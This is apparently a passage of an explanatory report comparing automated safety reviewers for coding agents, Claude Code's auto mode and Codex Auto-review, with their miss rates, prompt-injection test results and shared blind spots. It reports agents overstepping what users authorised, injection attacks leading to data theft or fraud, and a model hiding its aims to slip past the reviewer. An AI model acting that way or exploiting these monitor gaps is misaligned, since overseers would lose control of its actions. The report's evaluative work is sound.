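As with detectors, most blocks will be wrong if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would block about 48 harmless actions for each dangerous one it caught. But an agent that is wrongly blocked usually needs only one more attempt.

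The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier might catch nine in ten such actions or only seven in ten. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs.)

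The interval is much narrower for the synthetic thefts, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but it accounts only for chance variation. Real thefts may differ from synthetic ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its current documentation requires an approval to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and an approval normally covers only one action.

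Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

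### The Trajectory Labs test

None of those results measures resistance to real injections. To measure this, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent | Success rate without a reviewer | Success rate with a reviewer |
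|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Codex Auto-review) |

The zero successes are little evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because the models had already resisted nearly every attack. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode at most two attacks to stop. OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks left to stop, and successes fell from about 137 to 42.

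Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, although Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from it. The attacks had also been refined against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them against the systems in the test, so it was a static test by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*.

The number of attempts also makes the result look more certain than it is, because ten tries at one scenario are not ten independent tests. For 72 distinct scenarios with no successes, the highest true rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

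1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

Treating all 720 attempts as independent would give about 0.4%. The comparison between companies also leaves out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

In separate red-teaming by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

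Within weeks, an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. That figure is Rehberger's own estimate for one attack, not a general failure rate. It doesn't contradict the July result, which covered only attacks prepared in advance. Willison had already called Anthropic's claims big, and he worries more about injection than about agents that do damage by accident.

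### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks its access to the network. It has to ask the user for permission to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a second agent that answers those requests in place of the user.

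In an example of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

Inside the sandbox, fixed limits determine which actions are allowed, without involving the reviewer. Auto mode also allows routine actions by rule, but it sends most shell commands to the classifier. Claude Code has a sandbox too, which users can combine with auto mode.

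The two companies also made opposite choices about what the reviewer sees. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. A reviewer with this information could check which email an address came from, but text planted in that email can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Neither company's reviewer sees the agent's hidden reasoning.

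Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a denied action for one retry, but the approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that the reviewer may approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real ones, but the test sets differ too much for these figures to rank the two reviewers. Auto-review also caught 99.3% of synthetic injections aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the test also included deletions and tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

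Auto-review appears much less effective in the Trajectory Labs figures. If it had stopped 99.3% of the injections that would otherwise succeed, the attack success rate should have fallen from 19.03% to about 0.13%. The measured rate was 5.83%, more than 40 times as high. The tests used different attacks, and some of the July attacks may have needed no permission to leave the sandbox, so the reviewer would never have checked them. Even so, an operator can't rely on multiplying a model's attack success rate by a reviewer's published miss rate to predict how often attacks will succeed.

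### Blind spots that agent and reviewer share

Multiplying the agent's error rate by the reviewer's gives the chance that both fail only if their mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes will often be related, because both are language models and may lack the same information.

A human or automated reviewer may not know what a command will do. The same command to clear out old build files can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge the real effect of an action, and to examine any program the agent has written before letting it run. But a program that was already in the project appears only in tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive.

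In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that surveyed developers, tested six existing systems: auto mode, a rule-based checker, three guard models and a system that lets the agent see its own changes. On 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, between 14.8% and 21.2% of runs ended in harm, depending on the system. On 102 tasks where the harm lay in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the range was 35.3% to 94.1%.

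The paper's own system, Caper, copies the agent's working environment and runs each command in the copy first. It then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the software restores the copy. Harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. Caper blocked only one of 102 harmless tasks that looked the same as the dangerous ones.

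These results are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about the product as sold. Wu and colleagues ran it with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. They ran each task only once, and they were comparing competing systems with one of their own. The first set also mixes injections with the agent's own mistakes and dangerous requests from users. Still, a reviewer can't judge an effect it has no evidence of, whichever model it runs on.

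A trial run doesn't suit every action. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, so it cuts off the network and reports only that a program tried to connect. In the bookkeeper's example, the reviewer would still have to judge the email before the assistant sent it.

Auto mode, like CaMeL, can also treat a stranger's text as the user's own request if she pastes it into her message. In *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, auto mode allowed every test action presented to it when the instruction to act appeared in the user's message. This is partly what Anthropic intends, since users may ask for unusual things. *Ajar* scored auto mode on fewer actions than the other defences, because the model declined to propose some of them.

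The agent and its reviewer can even be the same model. Claude Code's auto mode normally uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its classifier, but it generally falls back on the session's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Anthropic has not published a comparison of miss rates when the agent and classifier are the same model and when they are different, so the size of this risk is unknown.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic suggests pairing action review with monitoring of the agent's reasoning, since each can catch things the other misses.

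### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and on cloud platforms such as Amazon's still had to switch auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review it.

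The exception was gone by 12 November. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records. In an unattended run in manual mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it.

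On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps from the following week, again for individual and team plans first. The published figures come from Claude Code, where most work happens in files that a programmer can restore. They may not apply to an assistant that sends messages or changes a customer's records, because it has fewer ways to undo a mistake.

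### Who answers for a wrong approval?

An employer can ask the bookkeeper why she approved an email. With auto mode, Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions and default rules, an administrator lists the systems to trust, and the user makes the request. All three influence the classifier's verdict, but no person decides whether to allow the particular action.

Users can also easily miss a wrong approval. Claude Code notifies users when the classifier blocks an action, but runs approved actions without notifying them. The reason given for a block usually names the rule that applied without explaining the judgement. Codex gives a written reason and keeps a record of its reviews on the user's machine, which makes later investigation easier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents,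 which found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review they can't inspect.

Legal responsibility will depend on contracts and local law, but in practice a company that lets an agent work on its customers' data will probably have to answer to those customers, whichever model approved the action. Anthropic also warns users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and isn't a substitute for review of sensitive operations. In March it even said that people who carefully check every action would arguably be worse off with the classifier. In its August announcement, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

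A company can build that advice into its settings. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule prompts the user even in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode. The classifier also treats a typed instruction such as "don't deploy until I've checked" as a reason to block, but this is weaker than a rule because the software may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation.

The bookkeeper's employer could apply the same division to her mailbox. An automated reviewer would handle routine actions, a fixed rule would block bulk forwarding, and she would approve any message that sends attachments to an address outside the company's list. She would then see few enough requests to read each one.
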